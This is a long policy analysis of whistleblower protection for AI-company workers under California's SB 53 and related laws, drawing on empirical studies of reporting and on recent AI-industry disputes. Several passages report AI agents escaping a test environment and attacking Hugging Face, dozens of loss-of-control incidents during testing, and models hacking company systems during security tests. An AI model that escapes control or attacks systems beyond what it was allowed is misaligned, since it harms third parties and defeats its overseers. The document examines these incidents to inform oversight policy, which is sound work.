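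**Section 1102.5** would have protected a warning that the test was unsafe only if the warning concerned a violation of law. The evaluator might have cited laws against hacking, but these generally require a person to act knowingly, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. The evaluator also could not easily have reported the company for not disclosing earlier warning signs. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that US law has no broad requirement to disclose alarming model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

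The evaluator would have had a stronger claim if the test had violated a duty in OpenAI's SB 53 framework. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing may help later employees. If a court decides that testing advanced models without adequate safeguards breaks state law, an employee could report similar testing as a violation under section 1102.5.

**The AI Whistleblower Protection Act.** The bill would probably have protected the evaluator if a manager had dismissed the warning and let the test continue. But if the company had responded by strengthening the test environment, its lawyers could have argued that the response was appropriate even though the model escaped.

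The company could also have called the danger speculative, because no such attack had been publicly known before. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to the public broadcaster KQED, which would help rebut that argument. It is less clear that a break-in at a software company endangers public safety. The evaluator would have needed to explain what else the model might attack once it was loose, but would not have had to predict a number of casualties.

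**The Great American AI Act draft.** This draft would have given more protection to an employee who reported the escape afterward than to one who warned about the test beforehand. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* classes the escape as a critical safety incident because it involved a failure of safeguards and a loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition, unlike those in the state laws, does not require actual harm. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the escape to a federal office, and an employee could have reported the company if it failed to do so. In early July there was no incident to report, so the evaluator would have needed to show that the test was already violating the company's framework or another federal rule.

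The older Illinois Act and New York's section 740 would probably have protected the same warning, but the employer could have argued that a likely break-in at one company was not a danger to public safety.

An evaluator who gave the same warning today would have much better evidence that a model might escape. Merken and Scarcella report that Anthropic has since disclosed that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Under SB 53, however, this evidence could also help the employer, because the company's lawyers could cite each escape that injured nobody as an example that fell far short of 50 casualties.

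## What studies and known cases show about legal protection and reporting

The differences between these laws matter only if legal protection affects whether workers report. The evidence suggests that it does, because people report more when they are less likely to lose their jobs for it. The size of the effect at an AI company is uncertain, since the best studies concern workplace injuries, fraud and students in a laboratory. None of these studies tests a severity threshold. There is less evidence from AI companies, and few of the known disputes there involve a danger that SB 53 would count as catastrophic.

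### A laboratory test of protection

In *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), 600 students at the University of Hamburg played a game in groups of four over 30 rounds. One student in each group played the employer, who could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, but a bystander would then lose at least 50. The employee saw what the employer had done and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only the request and had to pay for any investigation. At the end of the round, the employer could fire the employee unless that session's rules protected the employee.

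The computer randomly made each employee more or less productive than a replacement would be. Employers therefore had a financial reason to fire the less productive employees, and those employees could gain from any protection that reporting gave them. In the table, a false report is one made when the employer had not broken the rule.

| What earned protection | True reports, less productive employees | True reports, more productive employees | False reports, less productive employees | False reports, more productive employees | Reports investigated |
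|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 64% | 23% | 14% | 93% |
| Any report | 97% | 89% | 81% | 38% | 65% |
| A report that an investigation confirmed | 92% | 80% | 19% | 5% | 79% |
| The same, but investigations missed 30% of violations | 86% | 76% | 22% | 17% | 73% |

Protecting every report raised true reporting by more than 20 percentage points in both groups. It also produced so many false reports that prosecutors investigated fewer reports, and employers broke the rule about as often as when nobody had protection. Protecting only confirmed reports removed most of the false ones without significantly reducing true ones.

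The 81% figure is a poor forecast for SB 53. Mechtenberg and colleagues assumed that every report would satisfy the legal test of reasonable belief, so their experiment can't show how many unfounded reports that test would stop. They cite figures showing that OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 retaliation cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but a case can fail for many reasons, even when the worker made nothing up.

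The version with imperfect investigations is closest to the position of an AI evaluator, who can be right about a danger and still lose protection because a court estimates 45 casualties where the evaluator estimated 55. True reports were slightly less common in that version than with perfect investigations, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that uncertainty about protection does little to deter true reports. A fired student lost 40 points, worth about €2.67, and only if that round was one of the three that counted toward payment, whereas an evaluator could lose a career. The students also knew for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, while an evaluator has to judge a risk.

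### The cost of losing a job

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied how workers responded to large increases in unemployment benefits, which make it less costly to be fired. After benefits rose, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints seem to have had merit. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

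A seminar abstract with almost the same title, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, appears to describe an earlier version of this study. It estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law eliminated all job losses for whistleblowers. No actual law does that. Under SB 53, a fired evaluator still has to sue, and may be out of work in the meantime unless a judge grants an injunction. The 36.9% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the increase in ordinary safety complaints than as a prediction for any statute.

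The link between unemployment benefits and safety complaints may not carry over to AI companies. A worker who complains about a faulty machine may be the next person it injures, whereas an evaluator who warns about a biological weapon is mostly protecting strangers. Unemployment benefits are also very small compared with an AI researcher's pay, so a change that affects a warehouse worker's decision to complain might make no difference to a researcher's.

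### Why penalties seem to matter

In 1970, only California's courts recognized the "public policy" exception, the common-law rule that lets some fired workers sue. Courts in 15 states recognized it by 1980, and courts in 42 states did by 1990. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared injury rates in states that had adopted the rule with rates in states that had not yet adopted it. It found that adoption reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13 percent. The effect appeared within a year and lasted for several years.

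Statutes against retaliation had a much less consistent effect than the common-law rule. They reduced injuries more in states with larger penalties for employers who broke them. Johnson and colleagues think the common-law rule worked better because breaking it cost employers more, since they could owe punitive damages as well as lost pay.

This suggests that California's maximum civil penalty of $10,000 for each act of retaliation against an AI worker may have little effect. A large frontier developer would also face a lawsuit for damages, so the comparison with the weakest statutes isn't exact. The study also found a larger effect in companies with unions, which can explain the law to workers and help them file claims, but few AI researchers have a union.

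The study measured injuries but did not count reports, so fewer injuries could mean that workers complained more or that employers fixed hazards because they expected complaints. The common-law rule also protected workers who claimed compensation for their own injuries, so whistleblowing may account for only part of the improvement.

### Cash rewards

The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, pays whistleblowers between 15% and 30% of what their lawsuits recover. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions had increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain in some parts of the country, so the study compared those areas with the rest. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits.

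The additional money did not lead to many worthless claims. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case in the affected areas, and both its rate of joining lawsuits and the settlement rate rose by about 3%. Whistleblowers were no less likely than before to raise the problem inside the company first.

Different incentives may explain the apparent inconsistency between these results and the laboratory's many false reports. Students in the session that protected every report gained job security as soon as they filed one. A False Claims Act whistleblower is paid only if the case recovers money, which is closer to the incentive in the session that protected only confirmed reports.

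Dey and colleagues also tracked what happened to the whistleblowers. In their lawsuits, whistleblowers alleged that companies fired them in more than a third of cases and retaliated in some way in 79%. These figures come only from people who were already suing. In a sample of 89 career profiles, the average whistleblower found another job within about a year. Compared with similar colleagues at the same company, whistleblowers lost roughly $6,500 a year in income over the long term, while their expected reward was about $140,000. The income figure is an estimate based on the neighborhoods where people lived, so it could miss the losses of someone who earned less but did not move.

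A similar reward would do less for an AI worker in California. The largest civil penalty for a single violation of SB 53's publishing and reporting rules is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. An evaluator who earned $600,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work would lose $900,000, three times as much. If the evaluator had warned of a danger that broke no law, there would be no penalty to fund a reward.

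### A ruling that narrowed protection

Most of this research concerns laws or benefits that became more generous. The Supreme Court instead narrowed protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). It held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects employees who report securities violations to the SEC, but not those who report only inside their company.

Business Law Today's *What the Supreme Court's Whistleblower Decision Means for Companies* suggested that employees might start going directly to the SEC. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2025), in *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers*, also read the decision as favoring external reporting, but their legal analysis does not measure what employees did. No published study appears to examine how reporting changed after the decision.

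Such a study would be useful because SB 53 also makes protection depend on who reports and to whom. It would be hard to carry out because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still protects many employees who report securities fraud internally. Employees who knew about both laws might not have changed how they reported after the ruling, and those who knew about neither would have had no reason to.

### Thirty whistleblowers

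For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They recorded 58 facts about each case from interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where the sources were unclear.

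At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least 27% had a financial one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Fear of retaliation was a reason not to report in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a reason in at least 40%. These two obstacles may be about equally common, but a ban on retaliation addresses only the first.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, and at least 83% ended up reporting outside it. This supports laws that protect both kinds of report, since a worker may need to make both.

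Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favors famous cases, and includes only people who succeeded in reporting. Everyone in it who feared retaliation reported anyway, so the data cannot measure how many others stayed silent out of fear. Only 13% sought anonymity, a figure that is probably low because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous.

Another difference, which matters more for severity thresholds, is that an AI evaluator who objects to a release next week is predicting harm that may never happen. By contrast, at least 90% of these whistleblowers had what the study calls complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning its general scope and nature, and in 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing. Beri and Baker recommend an advice service to help workers judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Under SB 53, a worker might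 need the same help to judge whether a danger is large enough to meet the threshold.

### What can be inferred about a severity threshold

None of these studies varied how large a danger must be before the law protects a warning about it. The laboratory experiment varied the proof employees needed but kept the possible harm the same. The studies of real workers examined what workers lose when they are fired, the money available for reporting, and the legal right to sue. Any conclusion about SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion is therefore an inference.

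The safest inference is that, if protection encourages reporting, a law that protects only reports of dangers above the threshold should lead to fewer warnings about smaller dangers than a law that covers both. The studies do not show how large the difference would be. Moral motives are common, and some people will speak up without protection, as more than 60% of the students did when they saw a violation.

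A worker who understands the law has much the same protection when reporting a danger well above the threshold as they would if the law had no threshold. Nothing in these results suggests that excluding smaller dangers would make that worker more willing to report a large one.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that a severity threshold would prevent false reports. Requiring confirmation worked because confirmation depended on whether the accusation was true. A dishonest employee who wants job security can claim that a model endangers 60 people as easily as 40. Most of the protection against invented reports would come from the requirement of reasonable cause, while a threshold would stop some honest reports about smaller dangers.

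Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by changing the Hamburg game. They could vary the harm to the bystander from round to round, give the employee only a rough estimate of it, and protect reports only when the true harm exceeded a fixed amount. A comparison group would have the same protection with no minimum. Comparing the two groups would show whether employees stay silent about harms near the minimum, and whether they report the largest harms more often. The money at stake would still be trivial, so a survey of AI workers using realistic cases would be a useful second test.

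### Whether AI workers trust the government to act

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asked employees of leading AI companies how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent was either "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All", but they do not give the number of respondents. If ten randomly chosen employees had answered, the share of all employees at these companies who would give one of those two answers could be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 respondents, it would have to be at least 97%. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may also be more worried or more distrustful than their colleagues.

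Even so, the result fits Beri and Baker's finding about doubts that anyone would act, and the situation in California, where the Attorney General has no clear mandate over dangers that involve no violation of the law.

Workers do not seem to trust their companies' own channels much more. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews in which many insiders did not know, understand or trust the internal systems. Better figures may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what stops people from speaking up, as well as trivial details of the industry to identify respondents who don't work in it.

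Regulators may be able to change these attitudes without a new law. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know about whistleblower programs, doubt that regulators will investigate, or fear retaliation. They add that regulators increasingly issue press releases to address these problems. If such publicity persuades AI workers, New York's public request for reports could matter as much as some differences between statutes.

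### Disputes at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 most resembles an ordinary retaliation case. She had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. A *Wall Street Journal* report linked by Sayidali and colleagues identifies the product as "adult mode". OpenAI says it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies, and not for her objection to the launch.

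SB 53's burden-of-proof rules would help her if the Act covered her objections. But the Act lists specific kinds of model conduct, and a danger to children from sexual content involves none of them. She would need to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

Most other known disputes reached the public through journalists. AIWI's collection of whistleblower stories, last updated in March 2026, contains 22 cases chosen from more than 70. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous insiders who spoke between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI used public sources and did not ask the companies for their accounts. The table applies SB 53's current definition to six of these cases and to the executive's dismissal, although most of the events happened before the law took effect.

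| Company and date | What insiders raised or revealed | Would it meet SB 53's severity threshold and conduct list? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | An image generator that produced violent and sexualized pictures | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety tests cut from months to days | Possibly, for a particular dangerous model |
| Meta, August 2025 | Internal rules that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors | No |
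| xAI, September 2025 | A chatbot that produced child sexual abuse material | No |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | A product launch and risks to children | No |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | A Pentagon request to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Probably not |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A tool for finding employees who might have leaked information | No |

The shortened tests at OpenAI come closest. According to AIWI's summary, insiders said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing, in a process that once took six. They also said the company had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. A complaint that testing is too fast does not by itself identify a catastrophic risk. But if a tester could show that a released model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, the law might well protect the warning.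 If the company had promised longer tests in its SB 53 framework, any employee in California could report the broken promise without estimating casualties.

The dispute at Anthropic concerned a $200 million contract, and engineers raised concerns internally. SB 53's list of conduct does not include mass surveillance. An autonomous weapon could kill more than 50 people, but the law's exclusion for lawful federal activity would probably apply.

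Several of the other disputes involve serious harm to many people, but not a kind of harm that SB 53 covers. More than 30 current and former workers described the abuse material at xAI. SB 53 would not have protected these workers even if its threshold were a single victim, because producing such images is not on its list of covered harms. Protection for reporting legal violations is more useful here, since the material is illegal.

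These cases show that many of the disputes insiders will risk their jobs over fall outside the law for reasons unrelated to the number of victims. They can't show how often AI workers see dangers above the threshold. Journalists are more likely to hear about a harm that has already happened than about a model that might help with a weapon, and AIWI's collection would not include an employee who quietly warned the Attorney General.

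All 16 anonymous disclosures went to journalists, so SB 53 would not have protected them as reports of danger, however severe the danger was. Some of these insiders may have preferred the press because they expected officials to do nothing, and others may have had no suitable official to tell.

Named whistleblowers have had mixed results. Shane Jones reported a problem with Microsoft's image generator internally, then to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft changed some safety features, and AIWI lists Jones as still working there. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained unemployed.

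Anonymity may become harder to keep. In the February 2026 case, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news articles with internal communications and work out who could have known the leaked information.

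## Whether tying protection to stakes makes resistance likelier

Supporters of a severity threshold could argue that it encourages the most important objections. If a law singles out catastrophic risk, employees may find it easier to object when their company is about to skip a pause. Nobody has tested this directly. The argument has five premises:

1. Legal protection lowers the cost of objecting.
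2. When a law names catastrophic risk, workers learn that warnings about it are legitimate.
3. Workers can tell when a danger is above the threshold.
4. A decision to skip a pause usually creates a danger above the threshold.
5. A report can change the decision in time.

Resistance here means objecting to a manager or warning officials, since SB 53 does not protect refusals to work.

### The cost of objecting

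Research on job protection, benefits and rewards suggests that people report more when they have less to lose by it. But a ban on retaliation covers only part of what an AI worker can lose. The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention clawbacks of equity, which OpenAI once threatened to use against departing staff, although the Act's ban on contracts that prevent reports may cover some of them. Workers also fear losing the respect of their colleagues, which a court can't restore by giving them their job back. This fear was present in at least 47% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, slightly more than fear of retaliation, and they describe the AI industry as tight-knit.

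Protection can still change some workers' decisions without removing every drawback of reporting. LawAI expects more people to come forward if a law reduces their uncertainty or the effort of reporting. This is a good reason to protect workers who warn of danger, but it doesn't show that a severity threshold helps.

### A worker's chance of protection

Suppose a company fires a worker for warning of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects the worker only if the worker is a covered employee, the danger qualifies, and the worker can prove retaliation. The chance of protection is the product of the chances of meeting each condition. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

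| Law | Worker is covered | Danger qualifies | Worker proves retaliation | Chance of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| SB 53 open to all workers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SB 53 without the severity threshold | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Neither limit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The last figure is an upper limit because a real law with neither restriction would still require a substantial and specific danger, and some warnings would not meet that requirement.

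Multiplying the chances is correct only if they are independent, or if each one assumes the earlier conditions are met. They are probably not independent, because the employees who assess catastrophic risks are also the most likely to find one. Suppose workers make 100 warnings, 60 of them from covered employees. If 42 of those 60 concern a qualifying danger, and only 8 of the other 40 do, half of all warnings still qualify. But the calculation should use the share among covered employees, which is 42/60, or 0.7, so the chance of protection becomes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21.

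The difference between a 0.15 and a 0.5 chance of protection could matter to someone deciding whether to speak. An evaluator who would lose $900,000 in pay if fired, and who sees a 40% chance of being fired for objecting, has an expected loss of $360,000 without protection. If a successful claim would recover all the lost pay, a 0.15 chance of protection reduces the expected loss to $306,000, and a 0.5 chance reduces it to $180,000.

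An evaluator with clear evidence of a planned release that could kill thousands has much better odds than the average worker. If the first two chances are each 0.95, the result is about 0.45, so the limits do this person little harm. But a severity threshold can't raise a worker's chance of protection, because it adds a condition. If a threshold makes anyone more likely to resist, it must do so in some other way, such as by making the warning seem more legitimate, getting it more attention from officials, or making a law easier to pass.

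### Whether the law makes a warning legitimate

An employee who wants to delay a profitable release may worry about seeming disloyal or alarmist. SB 53 gives that employee an official term for the concern. The California Legislature wrote, in the text published by AGORA, that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The employee can quote this to a manager and present the objection as what the state expects of the company. This may ease the fear of losing colleagues' respect, which a ban on retaliation does little to address.

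LawAI suggests that news of a clearer statute might make workers more likely to come forward, even if older law already protects them. That is plausible, but it depends on the statute being clear, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves several important terms undefined.

Naming a threshold could also discourage people from warning about smaller dangers. An employee who learns that the state protects warnings about more than 50 casualties may conclude that a danger to 40 people is a private matter for the company. Supporters could reply that the law doesn't forbid such warnings, but that may not do much to reassure someone who fears for their job.

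Publicity could also lead workers to overestimate their protection. Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 protects workers who report "a safety practice that may not violate the law", but did not mention the threshold. A worker who heard only this might report a danger below it and have no claim if the company retaliated.

A legislature can get the benefit of naming catastrophic risk without making it a condition of protection. It could state in a law's findings that warnings about catastrophic risk are especially valuable, while protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger.

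### Whether workers can judge the size of a danger

An evaluator can measure how well a model explains a step in making a weapon, but the number of casualties also depends on factors that no test of the model measures, such as the attacker's skill, the location of the attack and the hospitals nearby.

Uncertainty about casualties matters more when the best guess is closer to the threshold. Suppose an evaluator's estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A best guess of 5,000 then means between 500 and 50,000, which is well above the threshold of 50. A best guess of 100 means between 10 and 1,000, so the evaluator can't be sure the threshold is met. With this margin of error, the same doubt applies to any best guess between about 5 and 500.

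An evaluator whose estimate ranges from 10 to 1,000 may well have reasonable cause to believe that the danger qualifies. But no court will have confirmed this when the evaluator decides whether to speak, so they may stay quiet to be safe.

The premise is therefore strongest for pathogens that spread between people, since almost any successful attack would far exceed the threshold. It is weaker for toxins and cyberattacks, and weakest for loss of control, where the harm depends on what the model does after it escapes. Governments struggle with similar uncertainty. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed. An employee may have only days to make such a judgment, while governments can take months.

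### Whether skipping a pause is usually catastrophic

Companies usually set pause thresholds at capabilities they consider extremely dangerous, so ignoring one would probably create a catastrophic risk. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a company in its position would have strong reasons to skip such a pause.

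If OpenAI had continued without the controls, an employee's warning could have met part of SB 53's definition, which lists unsupervised cyberattacks. The employee would still have needed evidence that a single attack could cause harm above the severity threshold and endanger public health or safety. A model able to shut down a power grid might meet both conditions, but one able to steal files from technology companies probably would not.

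The Hugging Face incident shows that a serious loss of control can fall far below the catastrophic-risk threshold. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General alleges about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Pho wrote that the state concluded the incident did not meet even SB 53's separate threshold for incident reports.

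Smaller failures may be common. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If both are right, many employees across the industry could have had good reasons to ask for a pause in testing, even without evidence of a catastrophic risk.

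A company might also argue that skipping a two-week pause adds only two weeks of risk. If an unsafe release carries a one-in-20 chance of a catastrophic attack each year, that is about 0.05 × 2/52, or one in 520. But SB 53's definition covers the whole risk from deploying the model, so the employee doesn't have to compare releasing it now with releasing it two weeks later. That comparison would be relevant only if the safeguards were certain to be ready by then, and a company that skips a pause may never finish them.

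The premise holds for many decisions to release a model that gives expert help with weapons. It is much less reliable for decisions to continue testing a model or using it internally, and a company often first has to consider pausing when it makes those decisions.

### Whether a report can arrive in time

Official action has been slow compared with a product launch. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026, and California served its subpoena 71 days later. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the subpoena as an attempt to compel more details about model security. The state sued on November 16, 118 days after the announcement. An employee who objects to a release planned for ten days later needs a response more than ten times as fast as that lawsuit.

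The comparison is a little unfair because the state was investigating something that had already happened. Officials might move faster to stop an imminent release, but they would still have to understand the test results and persuade a judge.

California's lawsuit may make it easier for them to act. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. If the court accepts that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, the Attorney General could act on some dangers even when no one has broken an AI statute. The order could matter more than the fines, since Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

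Workers can also report too late to affect a pause decision, which can be over in a week. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which was often soon enough because ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years.

An objection is most likely to arrive in time when it goes to a manager. Ganz and Koch point out that SB 53 does not require the company to act on it, even if harm is imminent. But a written warning makes it harder for executives to claim later that they did not know. That could matter in a case like California's, which alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly. Protecting internal objections is therefore especially important for pause decisions, and a severity threshold does the most harm when it applies to those objections.

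### The case for a high bar

SB 53 already protects trade secrets by limiting who may receive a danger report. A severity threshold adds little protection, since a warning about 60 casualties reveals about as many secrets as a warning about 40.

LawAI sees an advantage in limiting danger reports to employees responsible for safety, because they are probably best placed to assess risks. This supports a limit on who can report, but has little bearing on how large the danger should be. Beri and Baker add that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If officials regularly punished innocent companies because of false tips, companies would have less reason to obey the law. Careful investigation prevents this better than a casualty threshold, which a dishonest worker can meet by exaggerating.

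Officials' limited attention is a more serious concern. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and critics cited by Beri and Baker say only 30 to 50 people sift them. That is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. Suppose an AI office can investigate 20 reports a year. If a severity threshold reduces the reports it receives from 200 to 25, the office can investigate 80% of them instead of 10%. A worker who wants to warn of a catastrophic risk would then have more reason to think that someone will act on the warning.

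The office could get most of this benefit by sorting reports after they arrive, investigating the gravest first and setting the others aside while still protecting the people who sent them. Officials can also compare reports from several companies. Three small escapes at three companies might reveal a weakness in a testing tool they all use, even though no employee could see the pattern.

The best argument for a high bar is that a narrow law may be easier to pass. LawAI describes the early version of SB 53 as clearly drafted to minimize controversy and notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of it. Anthropic gave Senator Wiener's staff technical assistance and later supported the law, the San Francisco Public Press reports. In the model, a narrow law that is certain to pass gives a worker a 15% chance of protection. A broad bill that would give a 50% chance does better on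 average only if it has more than a 30% chance of passing, assuming the worker would have no protection if it failed.

Political support for SB 53 does not justify every restriction in it, however. The early draft that won over SB 1047's opponents also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, so limiting the final law to covered employees was not necessary to win their support. Legislators may also be able to pass more now than they could in 2025. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 that year, but in August 2026 it asked California to add rules on monitoring and security during development. That request did not concern whistleblowers, and one industry executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors.

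### What early and ambiguous warnings are worth

A company often has to decide whether to pause a release before the evidence of danger is clear. Suppose an employee's first tests suggest a 20% chance that a new model gives expert-level help with a weapon. Full tests will take six weeks, and the release is in three. A warning is most useful now, when a short delay could let the tests settle the question before release. But this is also when the employee has the weakest evidence that the danger is material and above the threshold. If the employee waits for the full results, the evidence may be excellent, but the model will already have been public for three weeks.

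Excluding such warnings also works against SB 53's purpose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing more evidence about AI risks. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report helped shape the law, argued that policy should draw on predictions and testing as well as observed harm. An ambiguous test result is this kind of evidence, and the company may have no duty to publish it.

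The law already protects early warnings in other dangerous industries. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws and found that the federal laws cover employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. Companies in these industries also have trade secrets to protect and dislike false alarms. AI risks are harder to assess than a cracked rail, so more warnings may be mistaken, but this also makes it less reasonable to expect workers to estimate casualties before reporting a risk.

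### Remedies that keep a role for stakes

**Official guidance** would keep the threshold but make it easier to understand. California's Attorney General could publish examples of who counts as a covered employee and which risks are material, including whether a security engineer is covered and whether a 1% chance of an attack is enough. The guidance would not bind a court, but an employee who relied on it would have good evidence of reasonable cause. An official advice service like the one Beri and Baker recommend could answer questions about individual cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative already offers free legal and technical advice, but Ganz and Koch, one of whom founded it, object that workers should not have to depend on charity. Guidance would not help anyone whose warning is clearly below the threshold.

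LawAI suggests a secure government office. The office could receive any reasonable warning, with protection for whoever sends it, and officials would use the severity of the danger to decide what to investigate first. New York comes closest to this in practice, with its attorney general's whistleblower portal and a general law that protects danger reports. The main drafting risk is that the law would protect only reports to the office. A company could then fire an evaluator who told a manager first, even though that is the fastest way to stop a bad release.

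A law that opened wider channels as the danger grew would follow the pattern of European and British law. A worker could raise any reasonable safety concern with a manager, report a substantial danger to officials, and go public only if the danger was grave and imminent. The law would also need to limit the technical details a worker could publish.

| Remedy | What the severity of the danger determines | Chance of protection in the model | Main weakness |
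|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Whether the worker has protection, as now | 0.15, but workers can better judge their own chances | Leaves out smaller dangers |
| Secure office | Which reports officials investigate first | Up to 0.5 | Needs expert staff, and separate protection for internal objections |
| Wider channels | How far the worker may take the warning | Up to 0.5 for a report to a manager | Public warnings could reveal dangerous details |

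California could begin with guidance, which requires no new statute. If the legislature reopens the law, protecting any reasonable warning to a manager or a secure office would do the most to support decisions to pause. The legislature could add a rule for public disclosure later. A threshold of 50 casualties may be sensible for deciding which reports an office reads first, but it is a poor test for whether an employee should be protected from being fired. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to design thresholds around the outcome they want and to replace a measure if it stops serving that purpose.
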